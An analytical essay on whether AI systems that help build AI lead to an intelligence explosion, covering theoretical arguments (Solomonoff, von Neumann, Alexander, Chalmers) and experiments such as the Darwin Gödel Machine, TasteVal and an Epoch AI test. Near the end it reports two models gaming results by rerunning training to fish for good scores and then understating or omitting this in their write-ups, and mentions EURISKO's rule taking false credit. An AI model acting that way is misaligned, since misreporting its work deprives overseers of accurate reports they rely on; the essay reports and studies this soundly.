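The same distinction divides theories of the intelligence explosion. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff worked out what might happen if AI systems took over the research that makes computers faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simple version. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. AI researchers then take over, and they run on the computers they improve. After the first two years their computers are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the following two years' work in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years:

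2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

In the model, computing speed would be infinite by then. The model can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe that, and whether rounds could really keep getting shorter is a separate question. The model describes a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, because the researchers never become cleverer and only have the same ideas sooner. The chips improve in every round, but only in speed, which is all the process needs to continue.

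Yudkowsky compared the compiler with a similar case to show how they differ. He first asked what would happen if someone gave engineers at the chipmaker Intel computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could learn from their design. He guessed that chips would double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. Then he supposed that the engineers were software running on Intel's chips. If those chips jumped six doublings ahead, the engineers would think and work 64 times as fast, and progress would speed up by the same factor.

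So the second case has the strong feedback that the compiler lacks. But Yudkowsky thought it missed the interesting part of an intelligence explosion, because it "does not deal with smarter minds but merely faster ones".

He pointed out that a chimpanzee can't do in 100 years what a human does in 95. He also doubted that more researchers can replace time, since ten thousand can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Yang's comparison of the two kinds of search fits this second point, because ideas that came after earlier results did better than the same number of ideas produced all at once.

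Recent models of an efficiency explosion, or labour explosion, have the same limitation as Solomonoff's. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also argues that even unlimited computation might not make AI better than people at everything. Performance may level off on tasks where no program can check the answers. This is the selector problem again, because a system with unlimited computation could make any number of attempts and still have no way to determine which one to keep.

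The paper gives a similar warning about measures of reliability. If a system's average time between mistakes rises without limit, this means only that its success rate on those tasks has reached 100%, even though the rise looks like an explosion. Another system might still solve much harder problems.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that there is little reason to think AI could go far beyond human intelligence. Chalmers replied that greater speed and larger numbers might almost be enough to get there, even if nobody could find much better algorithms. His example was a being that does the Manhattan Project's five years of work in a second, or 432,000 years of work in a day. He thought such a being would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice.

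He is right for anyone with a deadline, because the faster system can achieve more in a fixed time. But the Manhattan Project was a problem people could solve, and extra centuries don't help the chimpanzee. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of problems that today's researchers, human or artificial, would solve given enough time.

Yang's thesis contains a small piece of evidence on what extra time does for a fixed model. He and other colleagues made a language model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it would have ended its reasoning. Its score on a set of 30 competition problems rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems. After roughly six extensions, the score levelled off and the model tended to repeat itself. Newer models can use much more thinking time, but the pattern to look for is still that more time helps until the system reaches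 a problem that more time can't fix.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who hears that AI has made a company's research better should ask how good the company's best product is at a fixed time and budget. The budget has to include the failed attempts, the computation they used and the hours people spent checking them. The comparison should use a test that wasn't used to choose the best product, because otherwise the comparison will favour whichever producer made more attempts. Counts of code written or experiments run can't replace this comparison, though they may help explain its result.

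The assessor can then separate speed from skill by giving the older producer more time. Suppose last year's AI system, working for a week, finds a training method that scores 70, and this year's system finds one that scores 80 in the same week on the same chips. If last year's system also reaches 80 in ten weeks, the new system's advantage on this task is equivalent to working ten times as fast. If last year's system reaches only 73 after ten weeks and 74 after a hundred, no realistic increase in speed would have closed the gap, so the new system can find better methods than the old one could.

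## Does the maker's skill reach the product?

An AI system is capable of better research than its predecessor if it finds better training methods than the predecessor could ever have found. But the next model will be better only if something carries that skill into it, and other things may limit how good the model can be. An older and stronger doubt is that no maker can create anything greater than itself, so every round must lose something, however skilled the maker is.

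### Can a maker surpass itself?

The mathematician John von Neumann took this doubt seriously. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *John von Neumann*, he observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. An automaton, a machine that works by itself, needs a complete description of whatever it builds and rules for building it. It therefore seems bound to be more complicated than its product, and a line of machines that build machines should get simpler with each generation. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some have become far more complicated than their ancestors.

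Von Neumann's solution, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), was to keep the description separate from the machine. In his design, a constructor reads instructions from a tape and builds whatever they describe. The constructor stays the same size whether the tape describes a hinge or a factory, so it can build things more complicated than itself. To make it reproduce, von Neumann added a device for copying tapes and a tape that describes both the constructor and the copier. The machine first follows the instructions to build a new constructor and copier, then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. If a change to the tape leaves the constructor and copier working, every later generation inherits it, so a descendant can have parts that no ancestor had.

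A machine too simple to hold a general constructor and a copier can only make things simpler than itself. Von Neumann concluded that construction "is degenerative" below a critical size but "can become explosive" above it (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) later proved a version of this. It ranks entities by their capacity to generate others and proves that in most cases this rank falls irreversibly from parent to descendant, but that there is a threshold for avoiding the decline.

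So no general law makes products simpler than their makers. But the threshold supports Good's explosion much less than the word "explosive" suggests, because a more complicated machine may be a worse one. Most random changes to a working tape will damage the machine it describes. The constructor builds bad designs as faithfully as good ones, and working more precisely would not improve the designs. Improvement has to come from whatever selects the tapes. In nature that is survival, and in AI research it is the researchers and their tests.

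### An argument from ordinals

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argued from knowledge instead of complexity and reached a more pessimistic result. He proved that, under idealised conditions, if one agent knows another's code and knows that everything the other believes is true, the first must rank higher on a certain measure of intelligence. A designer would presumably know both things about its creation. If so, he argued, no machine could design a machine more intelligent than itself.

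The measure uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, later by ω·2, and much later by ω². Although ordinals go up without end, any descending sequence of them must stop. A sequence that starts at ω, for example, has to drop to some finite number at its next step. If that number is a billion, the sequence reaches zero in at most a billion more steps.

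Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. One that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a program is an ordinal notation if everything it prints is also an ordinal notation. It stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those its outputs stand for. An agent's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal represented by a program that the agent knows to be a notation.

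Suppose that agent X creates agent Y, that both believe only truths, and that X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. The proof then runs as follows:

1. If someone ordered Y to spend eternity listing all the notations it knows, Y would produce some list.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that would print the same list. X does not have to run it.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
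4. By definition, P is then a notation too, and X knows that it is.
5. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than everything on Y's list, which is exactly Y's intelligence level.
6. X's level is greater than the ordinal of every notation X knows, including P. So X's level is greater than Y's.

For example, if Y knows notations for all the finite numbers and for nothing higher, its level is ω. P then stands for ω, so X's level is at least ω + 1.

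If Y creates another agent under the same conditions, and that agent another, their levels form a descending sequence of ordinals, so the line must end. Alexander points out that even readers who don't accept the measure as one of intelligence have to accept that no infinite series of agents can exist in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. He thought this seemed to disprove an intelligence explosion, "or at least severely limit" it.

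Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, conceded that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measured, and that a child agent might be faster than its parent and better at solving problems even while its level fell. He also noted that the proof doesn't apply if two agents each write part of a third agent's code, keep their parts secret and trust each other, because neither knows the whole code. He compared this to a principle Darwin defended, that no line of organisms can go on forever unless its members occasionally have two parents. But if a single agent made both parents, and could work out the grandchild's code and truthfulness from theirs, the grandchild would still have a lower level than that agent.

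The proof is sound, but hardly any real designer meets its conditions. Knowing the code is the easier condition, because a company has its model's weights in a file and could in principle paste them into a simulation, which is all that step 2 requires. Knowing that the model is truthful is harder. Current models make mathematical mistakes, so they aren't perfectly truthful, and testing a model on ten thousand problems gives a developer good evidence about the next problem but no guarantee about all of them. Alexander argues that a designer who wants a highly intelligent product should design it to believe no mathematical falsehoods, but the designer may well aim at that without ever knowing that the attempt has succeeded.

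The theorem does little to limit what a machine can make. An agent that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, which is its equal. As Alexander notes, the agent can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know the same about itself, and by the theorem it would have to outrank itself. But it can still print the copy, because the theorem only limits which products a maker can know to be truthful. That would be a serious obstacle if each machine had to prove its successor reliable before switching it on, but AI developers train and test models instead.

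If intelligence is measured in ordinals, a series of agents could improve forever without any of them reaching their maker's level. Alexander imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the one before but all less intelligent than the master. If the master's level is ω, the sub-agents could have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on.

### An argument from computability

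Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who commented on Chalmers's article, based his objection on the theory of computation. Ordinary computers all belong to one class because each can compute whatever any other can, given enough time and memory. There are problems that no computer in this class can solve. For instance, Turing proved that no computer program can work out for every program whether it will eventually stop. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord argued that a machine in this class can never create one in a higher, "super-Turing" class, so a series that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. He also held that people are in the higher class, which would put even human-level AI out of reach.

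Chalmers's best reply is that intelligence varies enormously within the ordinary class. If human minds belong to it, then so do the minds of mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top. A superintelligent machine could be in the same class as we are and be much better. Chalmers also doubts that computers would be unable to produce a machine in the higher class, if nature allows such machines. The theory rules out creating one by calculation alone, but a computer that could manipulate physical processes might use them to assemble a super-Turing machine. He sees little reason to place people in the higher class. If they belong there, some natural process must put them there, and engineers might be able to use it too.

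Yampolskiy offers a shorter argument. Suppose a program can't solve a problem but rewrites itself into a version that can. The rewriting was then part of solving the problem, so the program could solve it all along, which is a contradiction. He concludes that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as that agent. The argument works only if "able to solve" includes building something else that solves the problem. In that sense, an amateur who can write a strong chess program is able to beat the world champion, but the amateur would still lose a game that the program would win.

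### Weak players, strong programs

Something very like this happened in 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, whom none of its programmers could have beaten. *Will computers ever become more intelligent than humans?* (Speaks, 2018) gives a simplified account of how the machine worked. It considered its possible moves, its opponent's possible replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, examining about 200 million positions a second. It scored the resulting positions and chose the move that led to the best outcome. The programmers had to use some human knowledge of chess to give it a way to score positions, but they didn't have to know which move was best, because the search found it.

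The makers of AlphaZero, a later program from Google, supplied even less. They gave it the rules of chess and a learning procedure, and it learned by playing against itself. After four hours of training, it played better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Its style was unlike that of any human player, so nobody could have taught it that style by example.

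Speaks uses AlphaZero to answer the claim that nothing can make a machine more intelligent than itself, and the answer is decisive for single abilities. AlphaZero also shows that makers don't have to understand their product, since it was enough for its makers to understand the learning procedure. Yampolskiy worries that a self-improving system might be unable to understand itself, just as a squirrel is not clever enough to understand a squirrel's brain. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander similarly argued that designing a system of greater than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can take a route quite different from that of human intelligence.

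Another argument on Yampolskiy's list is that a program can't output a program of greater algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Algorithmic complexity is also a poor guide to skill. A program that played perfect chess by following every possible line to the end of the game would be quite short, but no computer could finish running it. Practical chess programs are good because they find strong moves with limited computation, and a program's length doesn't measure that.

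But chess also raises a problem for Good, because skill at a task is different from skill at building something that does the task. Deep Blue's programmers built a machine that beat Kasparov, though none of them could play at his level. Kasparov could not have built such a machine, and Deep Blue could not design anything. If IBM's engineers had spent a year on their own chess and become 10% better at it, their next machine might have been no better. A year spent on search algorithms would have been much more likely to improve it. A maker's skill improves the product only if it affects something that the product's quality depends on.

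### When a better maker makes the same thing

With some methods of making things, the maker's skill has very little effect on the product. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way to create human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. As he remarks, better sex does not produce genius babies. Parents carry out the process but don't design the baby, so doing their part better doesn't change the design.

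Brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, has the same weakness beyond a certain point. A crude emulation may not work at all, so early gains in accuracy matter a great deal. Once the emulation does everything the original brain does, further accuracy adds nothing, so a perfect emulation of an average mind would still be average. Chalmers thinks that emulation could still help indirectly. Emulated researchers on fast hardware might find another way to build more intelligent systems, or engineers might learn to modify the emulated brains. In both cases the gain would come from changing the design.

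Chalmers heard a third example from a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley, who suggested that the argument about designing machines might also apply to teaching people. A superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. This parody copies Good's argument almost word for word, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that it may fail because we can't train a superteacher in the first place, because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, or because the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns.

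The reasons for failure differ from case to case, and so do the remedies.

| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The design is fixed | Parents pass on genes they did not design | The power to change the design |
| An input is limiting | A skilled carpenter has only soft, knotty wood | Better material, or more of it |
| The product is near its limit | A program already plays perfect draughts | Nothing, except a harder task |
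| The receiver can't absorb more | A pupil can't follow a brilliant lecture | A more able pupil, or a lecture that suits this one |
| Maker and user have different standards | A carpenter perfects hidden joints for buyers who want lighter chairs | Agreement on what counts as better |

Yampolskiy gives draughts (checkers) as an example of a problem that researchers have completely solved, so no amount of intelligence can improve on the solution. He also points out that if one version of a program is better at chess and the other at poker, nobody can say which is the improvement without first deciding how much each game counts.

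A limiting input may block skill completely, but more often it weakens the effect. Economists often describe such cases with a formula like

*Q* = *S*ᵃ × *I*¹⁻ᵃ,

where *Q* is the quality of the product, *S* the maker's skill, *I* the quality or supply of the input, and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much depends on skill. If *a* is 0.3 and the input stays the same, doubling the maker's skill raises quality by only 23%, and a 10% gain in skill raises it by 2.9%. The proportionality thesis requires at least 10%. With this formula, that happens only if *a* is 1 or if the input improves along with the skill.

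An assessor can find out whether an input is limiting by changing the maker and the input separately. Suppose an old and a new AI system each design a model, once with last year's supply of chips and once with this year's, and the models get these invented scores:

| Designer | Last year's chips | This year's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Old AI system | 60 | 75 |
| New AI system | 61 | 85 |

The better designer hardly matters with last year's chips, because there isn't enough computation to use its ideas, but it adds 10 points with this year's. A company that reported only its actual rise from 60 to 85 might credit the new AI system with all 25 points, but the new chips alone would have added 15 of them.

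### Scholars and coaches

Teaching and coaching provide evidence on whether people who excel at something are also good at producing excellence in others. In *The Relationship Between Research and Teaching*, Hattie and Marsh (1996) found almost no relationship between academics' research and the quality of their teaching, though universities often assume that good researchers make good teachers. Across 58 studies, the average of 498 correlations was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in research therefore account for less than half of one per cent of the variation in teaching.

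These studies compared academics who all knew enough to hold a university post, so they don't show that teachers can do without knowledge of their subject. Also, much of the evidence on teaching came from students' ratings, and students may rate a lecturer highly for reasons other than how much they learned.

Basketball gives the opposite result. *Why do leaders matter?* (Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, 2011) used data from about 15,000 professional games in the United States to study which coaches win. A coach's ability as a player some twenty years earlier strongly predicted his team's success, and former stars made the best coaches. Wins are a better measure of the product than ratings. But coaches aren't randomly assigned to teams. A famous former player may get offers from better teams or attract better players, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this.

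Both findings may be right. A coach's players do the job he used to do, at nearly the same level, whereas a professor's latest research may have little to do with a first-year course. Perhaps skill carries over best when the learner does the same work as the teacher and is not far behind. The two bodies of research measure things too different to establish this, but experiments with AI models fit the idea that skill carries over best when the learner is not far behind.

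### Models that train models

AI developers often train one model on the output of another, a method they call distillation. The model that supplies the output is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student, which is usually smaller and cheaper to run. In ordinary pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. If the text reads "She poured the coffee into the cup", the model learns only that "cup" was the right answer. A teacher gives a probability for every possible word, perhaps 70% for "cup", 20% for "mug" and almost nothing for "cloud", so the student also learns that "mug" would have been a sensible guess. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

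*L* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible words. *L* is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In a simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes answers to a set of questions, and the student trains on those answers as if they were ordinary text.

*Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the simpler form, the strongest models were often not the best teachers, even though the student learns to imitate the teacher. The researchers had 20 models answer the same questions, trained five small models on each set of answers, and tested how well the students followed instructions. A larger model sometimes taught worse than a smaller one from the same family. The quality of the answers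 alone predicted the results poorly. Predictions improved when the researchers also considered how well the answers suited the student, which they judged by how low a probability the student assigned to them before training.

Those models are long out of date, and the students were small even then, so the study can't show whether today's best models are good teachers. Its more lasting point is that how well a model teaches depends on which student it is teaching.

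In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani, Weers and colleagues (2025) studied the form of distillation that uses the teacher's probabilities. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's error. For a given student, a better teacher helps up to a point, after which the student gets worse as the teacher improves. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The paper attributes it to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on their size.

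The student did worse with the better teacher than with a weaker one, which is a stronger result than if it had merely stopped gaining from better teachers. In some of the experiments, though, the student ended up better than its teacher. Imitation therefore doesn't always limit a product to its maker's level, even though the training formula rewards nothing else.

### Is designing AI like teaching?

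Chalmers noted that a defender of Good could say AI design differs from teaching, but he did not develop the point. The most important difference is that a schoolteacher has to take the pupil's brain as it is, while AI developers choose the new model's size, architecture, training data and training time. When they run into a capacity gap, they can build a larger student model. Teachers can't do this, which is a large part of why a teaching explosion seems absurd.

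AI systems can help make their successors by teaching them or by engineering them. A model teaches when it writes training examples for a new model, or marks its answers, and people have already settled the new model's design. The new model is then as fixed as a pupil's brain, and a better model may be no better as a teacher, for the reasons the distillation studies found. A model works as an engineer when it proposes a new training method, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in Yang's experiment. The small model trained with Sonnet's method did not have to understand or imitate anything Sonnet knew about mathematics, just as AlphaZero did not have to learn chess from its programmers.

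Good's argument needs engineers, and an AI system in that role can build a larger student, while the superteacher has to work with a fixed brain. But a larger student takes more chips and more data to train, and a company that has neither must keep the small one, however good its ideas for a large one may be. Better methods can get more out of the same chips and data. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the methods improve and how much more computation each better model takes.

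## Is the better AI also a better builder of AI?

Finding better ways to make AI is one of thousands of tasks an AI system might be good at. A new model may be better than its predecessor at most of the others and still be no more useful for building the next model.

### One intelligence or many abilities

Some critics of Good's argument think a better AI may not be a better builder of AI. They point out that "intelligence" covers a wide range of abilities, from proving theorems to making friends, and that these may be largely independent of each other. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could design a chess champion without being able to play like one. If abilities are independent in this way, there may be no single quantity that both rises with each new machine and determines how good the next one will be. It would then make little sense to talk of intelligence growing in proportion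 to itself.

Defenders reply that the argument doesn't need a single quantity. If a machine is better than people at every cognitive task, it is better than them at improving any ability X, because improving X is itself a cognitive task. For the same reason, it is better at improving the ability to improve X, and at building a machine that is good at every cognitive task. They conclude that it can build a machine better than itself, however many separate abilities there are.

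The reply depends on the word "every", so it applies only to a machine that is already better than people at designing AI. It leaves open whether a system that excels at most things will excel at this one. It also compares the machine with people, while a chain of improvements depends on how each machine compares with the one before. Suppose a machine is 5% better than people at improving any ability. Its successor knows more law and medicine but is also 5% better than people at improving any ability. Both fit the defenders' description, but the successor is no better at building AI than the first machine.

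The objection is also weaker than it seems, because self-improvement doesn't require all abilities to rise together. It requires each system to be better at building AI than the last, and the abilities people care about to loosely track that improvement, as Chalmers allows. Researchers can measure whether AI systems are getting better at building AI.

### Recursive gain

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines this measurement precisely. A round shows positive recursive gain if the producer helped make its successor, meaning that changing some part of the producer would have changed how the work went, and if the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer would need, or a larger one with the same work and information. Sunehag uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when such gains continue along a chain of systems.

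"Comparable" here means that Sunehag measures each improvement against the system that makes it. Suppose system A scores 60 on some test and builds system B, which scores 70. The relevant figure for B is the work it needs to build a system that scores 80. B can probably build one that scores 75 with less work than A could, simply because B starts closer to 75, so that comparison would not show that B is the better builder.

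That figure still depends on two things, the skill of the builder and the difficulty of the job. These invented numbers separate them:

| Builder | Work to improve A by 10 points | Work to improve B by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| B | 60 hours | 120 hours |

B is the better builder because it needs 40% less time than A for either job. But B is also harder to improve, so it needs 120 hours to improve itself while A needs only 100, and there is no recursive gain. There would be one if B could improve itself in 80 hours. Researchers have to give both systems the same job to find out whether the better AI is also the better builder.

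A system can show recursive gain without being intelligent. Sunehag's example is a procedure that looks up words in an unordered catalogue. As it searches, it divides the entries into groups and keeps them, so later searches can start from those groups. Over a chosen series of requests, each round lets the procedure find two more words within a fixed budget and takes less work than the round before. The work per round can't keep falling forever. If it is counted in whole steps and the first improvement takes 1,000, the count can fall at most 999 times, so a longer series of gains has to involve larger improvements.

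The result also depends on whether we count human or machine work. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and a million hours of computation, and the next comparable one takes 400 hours of researchers' time and three million hours of computation. That is a recursive gain in human work but a loss in machine work. Sunehag recommends keeping separate totals. If researchers' time was holding the project up, the second improvement will arrive sooner even though it takes more computation.

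### Letting the improved system do the next improvement

One way to give both systems the same job is to run the process twice. In one run, each improved version makes the next improvement. In the other, the original system makes every improvement, so the product can get better but the builder stays the same. If the first run produces a better product after the same number of rounds, the improved versions were better builders. If the products are equally good, the gains came from repeated effort rather than a better builder.

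Long before language models, people tried to write programs that improve their own way of improving. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, revised its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. But one rule earned a high rating just by attaching its name to discoveries that other rules had made.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues revived the idea in 2023 with the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. They wrote a short program, the improver, that prompted a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and kept the best. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve. STOP selected for skill at building, because it chose between new improvers by estimating how well each one improved other programs, as Li, Li and Li (2026) explain in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, a review of such systems.

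In STOP, the improver got better from round to round with GPT-4 as the language model, but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The procedure was the same, so the loop alone did not guarantee improvement. GPT-3.5 proposed changes that damaged the improver, and the damaged improver then had to make the next change. STOP never altered the language model, so the ability that the improver relied on came from outside the loop.

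The Darwin Gödel Machine, published in 2025, is a larger experiment of the same kind, and it includes the comparison with a fixed builder. It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own code, producing a new agent. The new agent takes a coding test and enters the archive if it still works and can still edit code. Any agent in the archive may become the parent of a later one, even if it isn't the current best.

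After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which people had removed unsolvable tasks. The original agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The comparison runs used a smaller set of 50 Polyglot tasks:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 14% |
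| Best agent when the original makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent when improved agents make the changes | 50% | 38% |

On SWE-bench, a builder that never improved achieved 19 of the 30 points. The other 11 are the evidence that improved agents were better builders. The corresponding gap on Polyglot is 10 points, but that is only five tasks out of 50, so some of it could be luck.

The share of new agents that could still edit code is a more direct measure of skill at building. In the SWE-bench experiment, that share was 51.3% when improved agents made the changes, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change.

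The archive contributed more than any other part of the system, including the improving builders. When the researchers removed it, so that the system could no longer go back to earlier agents, the best SWE-bench score was 23% and Polyglot stayed at 14%. People had designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and no agent could change either, so neither improved as the system ran.

The experiment was also a favourable case. Changing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at fixing bugs in other people's software has a good chance of getting better at modifying itself. A model that improved at medicine would have no such advantage. Even between two coding tests, the gains carried over unevenly. The best agent from the SWE-bench experiment scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench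 score only from 20% to 24.5%.

The language model stayed fixed here too, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making all the changes. Agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to summarise a long history before they ran out of room, and to write several possible fixes and pick the best. Such changes help a model use its existing abilities better. They can improve performance a lot, as the rise from 20% to 50% shows, but nothing in the loop trained a more able model.

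*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes two later systems that change how the loop selects agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine rates an agent by the estimated long-term success of all its descendants, which makes sense only if the agents with the best test scores are not always the ones that produce the best successors. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, develops the evaluators alongside the agents, so the standard changes as the agents do.

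Zhang and colleagues use Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, where a system gets better at its tasks, and strong self-improvement, where the mechanism that makes the improvements also improves. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. The 11 points on SWE-bench are some evidence of it, because the agents were part of the mechanism and got better at their part. But the rest of the mechanism (the model, the archive and the tests) stayed as people had made it.

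### AI systems as AI researchers

Making a new model takes much more than rewriting the software around an old one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. It uses eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

The model under test described each experiment in words, and a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the code, ran the experiment on a single specialised chip and reported the results. The model then designed its next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the standard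 for it. Since the same agent did everyone's coding, differences in the results came mainly from the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

The main measure is how much chip time a model needs to match the experts. If the best expert reaches a given score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts.

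These models all did the same task, so this is a fair comparison of them as builders, at least for one part of building AI. Newer models are far better at the task than older ones. Their efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

The results also bear on the objection that intelligence is not one thing. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's efficiency with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and found that the two were closely correlated. Since December 2025, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. The correlation doesn't show that general ability produces research skill, since companies may have trained both at once. But we would not expect such a close correlation if the ability to build AI were independent of models' other abilities.

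But efficiency is a form of throughput. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final result after the full 40 hours, which doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. So the recent surge has mostly been in how soon models reach a good result, while the quality of their best result has risen more steadily.

The experiments favoured the models in one respect, because each returned a clear score, which real research often doesn't. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the scores. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to make either drop statistically significant, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with scores. The difference in spending also worked against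 the models. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, so equal budgets would probably have favoured the model more.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether models could solve a harder problem: discovering a new training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on.

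On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out. A company that used such a researcher would need people to check each claim, and their time should count toward the total human work.

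Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. So the task required the persistence and skill to implement the idea as well as the idea itself.

The test covers only one discovery, and that discovery set a high bar. SDPO is a published success, and for every published success, many projects by capable people fail. A typical human researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched SDPO either. But the result does show that these two models could not reliably produce advances of that size.

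Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the target score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for chips. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and scored them two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

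The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested the ideas on small, hand-made or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented these as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

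Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that the software around the model caused the failures.

### Good at choosing, poor at inventing

Opus 4.8, whose papers the reviewers rejected, also took part in TasteVal as a researcher. It was 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, which is about equal given the margin of error. So a model can be nearly as good as an expert at choosing experiments and still be unable to produce an acceptable paper.

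The models' submissions in TasteVal partly explain this. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort 540 of the final submissions by how novel they were. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined known methods, and some changed the structure of a known method. None contained a component new to the literature. The system also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed ones, and found no inventions there either.

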